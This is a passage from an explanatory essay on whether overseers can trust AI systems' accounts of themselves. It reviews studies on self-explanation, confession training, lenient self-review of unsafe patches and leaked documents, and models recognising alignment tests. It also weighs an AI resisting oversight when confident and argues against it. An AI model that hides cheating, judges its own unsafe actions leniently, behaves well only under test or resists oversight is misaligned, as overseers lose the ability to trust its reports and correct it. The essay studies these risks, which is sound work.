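The paper attributes the difference to privileged self-knowledge. A model that reasons in writing before it answers could instead be drawing its explanation from that text, which the other model never saw. But the Gemma models do not reason this way, and their own explanations still did slightly better.

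This is some of the most direct evidence that an outsider can make better predictions by listening to an AI. The advantage of the AI's own explanations is small, however, since the other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. For a predictor that starts at 70% accuracy, a lead of 4.3 points on this scale means about 1.3 more correct predictions per hundred.

The outside explainers were also a fairly weak comparison. They were explaining why they had given the answer themselves, and they hadn't studied the target's other choices. The researchers excluded models from the target's own family, so they didn't test whether a closely related model could have explained its choices just as well. The same objection applied to the early self-prediction experiments.

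Between 5% and 15% of explanations were what the paper calls highly misleading, meaning all five predictors predicted wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men and which the principle did not explain.

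Explanations helped least with these moral dilemmas, where the average score was 6%, compared with 43% for questions about diabetes. Overseers would more often ask an AI about its conduct than about diabetes, so this result is discouraging. The models had no clear reason to misreport in any of the cases, and the paper leaves open how their explanations would compare if they had one. It also warns that an average of this kind may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

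### Training models to confess

Developers can try to give models an incentive to report honestly. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a version of GPT-5 to produce a confession when asked for one after its main answer. The confession must give a full account of how well the model complied with its instructions and policies.

The method depends on keeping two rewards separate. The model's reward for the confession depends only on how honest the confession is, and does not affect its reward for the main answer. If admitting to cheating reduced the model's reward for the task, training would teach it not to admit cheating. With separate rewards, a model that has cheated gains nothing by hiding it in the confession, and admitting it is usually easier than producing a consistent cover story.

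Joglekar and colleagues tested the model on situations unlike those in training, including some where it could gain by exploiting a flaw in how its work was scored. When its main answer contained a lie or left out a failing, the model often admitted this in its confession. Training made the confessions modestly more honest.

An AI's confession that it broke a rule can be far more useful to an overseer than its promise not to break one. In a hypothetical case, an agent breaks a rule in 2% of its tasks, confesses in 80% of those cases and wrongly confesses in 5% of the others. A confession would then raise the overseer's estimate of the probability that the agent broke the rule from 2% to about 25%, and the absence of one would lower it to about 0.4%. Such accuracy is easier to reach with confessions than with forecasts, because the agent's actions are already in its context and it only has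 to recognise what was wrong with them.

The same fact limits how much confessions can support premise 4. They describe what the agent has done, so they help with forecasts only by adding to its record. An agent's confession to leaking a file comes too late to prevent that leak. A model also can't confess to something it does not recognise as misconduct.

Training in self-report may at least carry over from one kind of question to another. The models in *Would this change your answer?* learned to judge whether edits to real conversations would change their behaviour. They also became much better at judging whether a hint had determined their answer to a question, although their training included no examples of that task.

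### Lenient judgments of one's own actions

Some developers already have agents check themselves. A coding agent may review its changes before submitting them, or judge whether its next action is safe. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in this role and found that the models tend to judge an action more favourably when the conversation implies it was their own.

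The researchers kept the action the same and changed where it appeared. In the baseline condition, a user presented a piece of code in a new conversation and asked the model to rate it. In another condition, the code appeared in the model's own previous turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In a third, the model wrote the code and rated it in a single response.

One test used real programming problems, which made it possible to check whether each patch worked. When a model rated patches in a new conversation, the chance that it would rate a working patch above a broken one was 0.99. That chance fell to 0.92 when the model gave the rating in a follow-up, and to 0.89 when it gave the rating in the same response as the patch. Most of the drop came from broken patches, whose ratings rose more than those of working ones.

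In another test, Khullar and colleagues planted comments in the code that looked like maintainers' notes and contained unsafe requests. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed these requests. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when asked after it had disclosed them itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

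Giving the model more time to reason did not reliably remove the bias. The bias was strongest when the model had just produced the action itself, and telling a model that it had written something was not enough to produce it. Khullar and colleagues warn that developers who test a monitor on code from other sources may therefore overestimate how reliable it will be in use.

Rating an action is a different task from predicting one, but the result counts against trusting the AI's point of view in general. The model in the new conversation had the same weights and no memory of writing the code, and it judged the code more accurately. Overseers can easily use this by pasting the action into a new conversation before they ask about it. They can't do that with a confession, which is by design a model's report on its own previous answer. Training that rewards only honesty might offset the model's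 leniency toward its own work, but Khullar and colleagues did not test this.

### The weak points in overseers' evidence

Overseers who distrust an AI's account of itself have to rely mainly on records of how it has behaved. Much of this evidence comes from tests, and models increasingly suspect when they are being tested. Apollo Research reported in *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (Often) Knows When It's in Alignment Evaluations* (2025) that the model often recognised alignment tests. In the simulated cybersecurity challenges described earlier, Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 suspected an alignment test more often than Mythos 5 did.

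At worst, a model's suspicion that it is being tested could make a long record of good behavior worth very little. Suppose a model completes 500 tests without misconduct. If the tests are a fair sample of how it behaves, an overseer can be 95% confident that its rate of misconduct is below about 0.6%. But if the model suspects a test in 96% of cases and always behaves well when it does, only 20 of the tests are informative. The overseer can then be 95% confident only that its rate of misconduct when it doesn't suspect a test is below about 14%.

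The real loss is probably smaller. A model can suspect a test without acting differently, and one that often suspects tests may also suspect them in ordinary use and be just as careful there. But an overseer can't tell from the test results alone whether either is true.

An AI might know whether it would act differently if it were sure nobody was testing it, which its overseers can't easily measure. But a question about misconduct is one of the easiest tests to recognise, so a model that behaves well only for its evaluators will probably give them a reassuring answer too.

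Overseers with access to a model's activations can look for evidence there, but the available tools are limited. *Would this change your answer?* gave a strong AI predictor a transcript of a model's behaviour and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would have changed that behaviour. The predictor could also use one of three tools that turn activations into words or labelled features. All three had helped earlier investigators find habits that researchers had deliberately trained into models, but none improved the predictions for either target model or for any of the three families of predictor.

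The tools usually picked up both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. Among the claims where the edit mattered, one tool's descriptions stated that connection only 0.6% of the time. Probes trained to detect one specific decision, such as a coming tool call, have done much better, but an overseer has to know which decision to look for before training such a probe.

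These weaknesses make overseers' forecasts less accurate, but they don't make an AI's assurances more informative. An overseer who can trust only 20 of 500 tests should be less sure that the model is safe, and the model's denial still changes that confidence by the same small factor. The weaknesses are a better reason to collect records from ordinary use, where the model has less cause to suspect a test, than to rely on its assurances.

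### Accepting oversight when the AI may know better

If overseers' evidence can be this poor, an AI with good values may sometimes know better than they do that it would act well. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, addresses this case and asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, even if it is confident in its reasoning.

They argue that because people can't yet verify whether an AI's values and abilities are good enough for them to trust its judgment, an AI with good values would be unlikely to adopt a policy of resisting human controls. Claude may still disagree openly and refuse to take part in work it finds morally abhorrent. But if someone with the proper authority tries to stop Claude, it should not lie, sabotage the attempt or try to escape.

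Askell and Carlsmith do want accurate self-reports. They ask Claude to try to predict its own behaviour correctly when someone asks, and to behave in the same way whether or not it thinks it is in a test. But they also warn that training may have given a model flawed values without the model being aware of it, so they do not treat its confidence as a substitute for oversight. They set out four possibilities:

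| | The model accepts oversight | The model resists oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Its values are good | Very little is lost | Catastrophe may well be avoided, but by luck |
| Its values are bad | People can avert a disaster | The result could be catastrophic |

This policy can do harm when it restricts a model that is right about itself. Suppose Claude is partway through work that will do a great deal of good, and someone with authority over it orders it to stop because of a false alarm. Claude may have excellent grounds for thinking the alarm is false, but stopping still wastes the work. Better self-knowledge would not help, because the policy depends on what people can verify rather than what Claude knows. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Anthropic may impose restrictions it would regret if it could verify Claude's trustworthiness. In discussing open problems, Anthropic also admits there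 is "something uncomfortable" about asking Claude to act in ways that its ethics might ultimately reject.

They reply that the expected harm is low and the expected benefit high. The example of the 10,000 systems shows how much this depends on the stakes. Suppose a check does harm *c* each time it holds back a good system and prevents harm *L* each time it stops a bad one. If 2% of the systems are bad, the check is worthwhile when 0.02*L* is greater than 0.98*c*, so *L* must be more than 49 times *c*. After a denial, *L* must be more than 51 times *c*. An overseer with good reason to keep the check before hearing the AI's assurance would therefore almost always have good reason to keep it afterwards.

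Under a policy that allows AIs to resist oversight whenever they are confident, AIs that are confident but wrong may resist too, and overseers can't yet tell them from the ones that are right. One good system's correct judgment about itself doesn't change this unless the system can give people evidence that a bad system couldn't give as easily.

The argument is much weaker for modest risks. A check that delays useful medical research by a month to prevent a minor leak may fail the 49-to-1 test, and overseers would then hardly need the AI's assurance to justify dropping it. Askell and Carlsmith also present the arrangement as temporary and expect to give Claude more autonomy as people develop ways to verify its judgment and gain experience with it. If AIs take on more valuable work before those methods exist, holding back the trustworthy ones will sacrifice more value every year.
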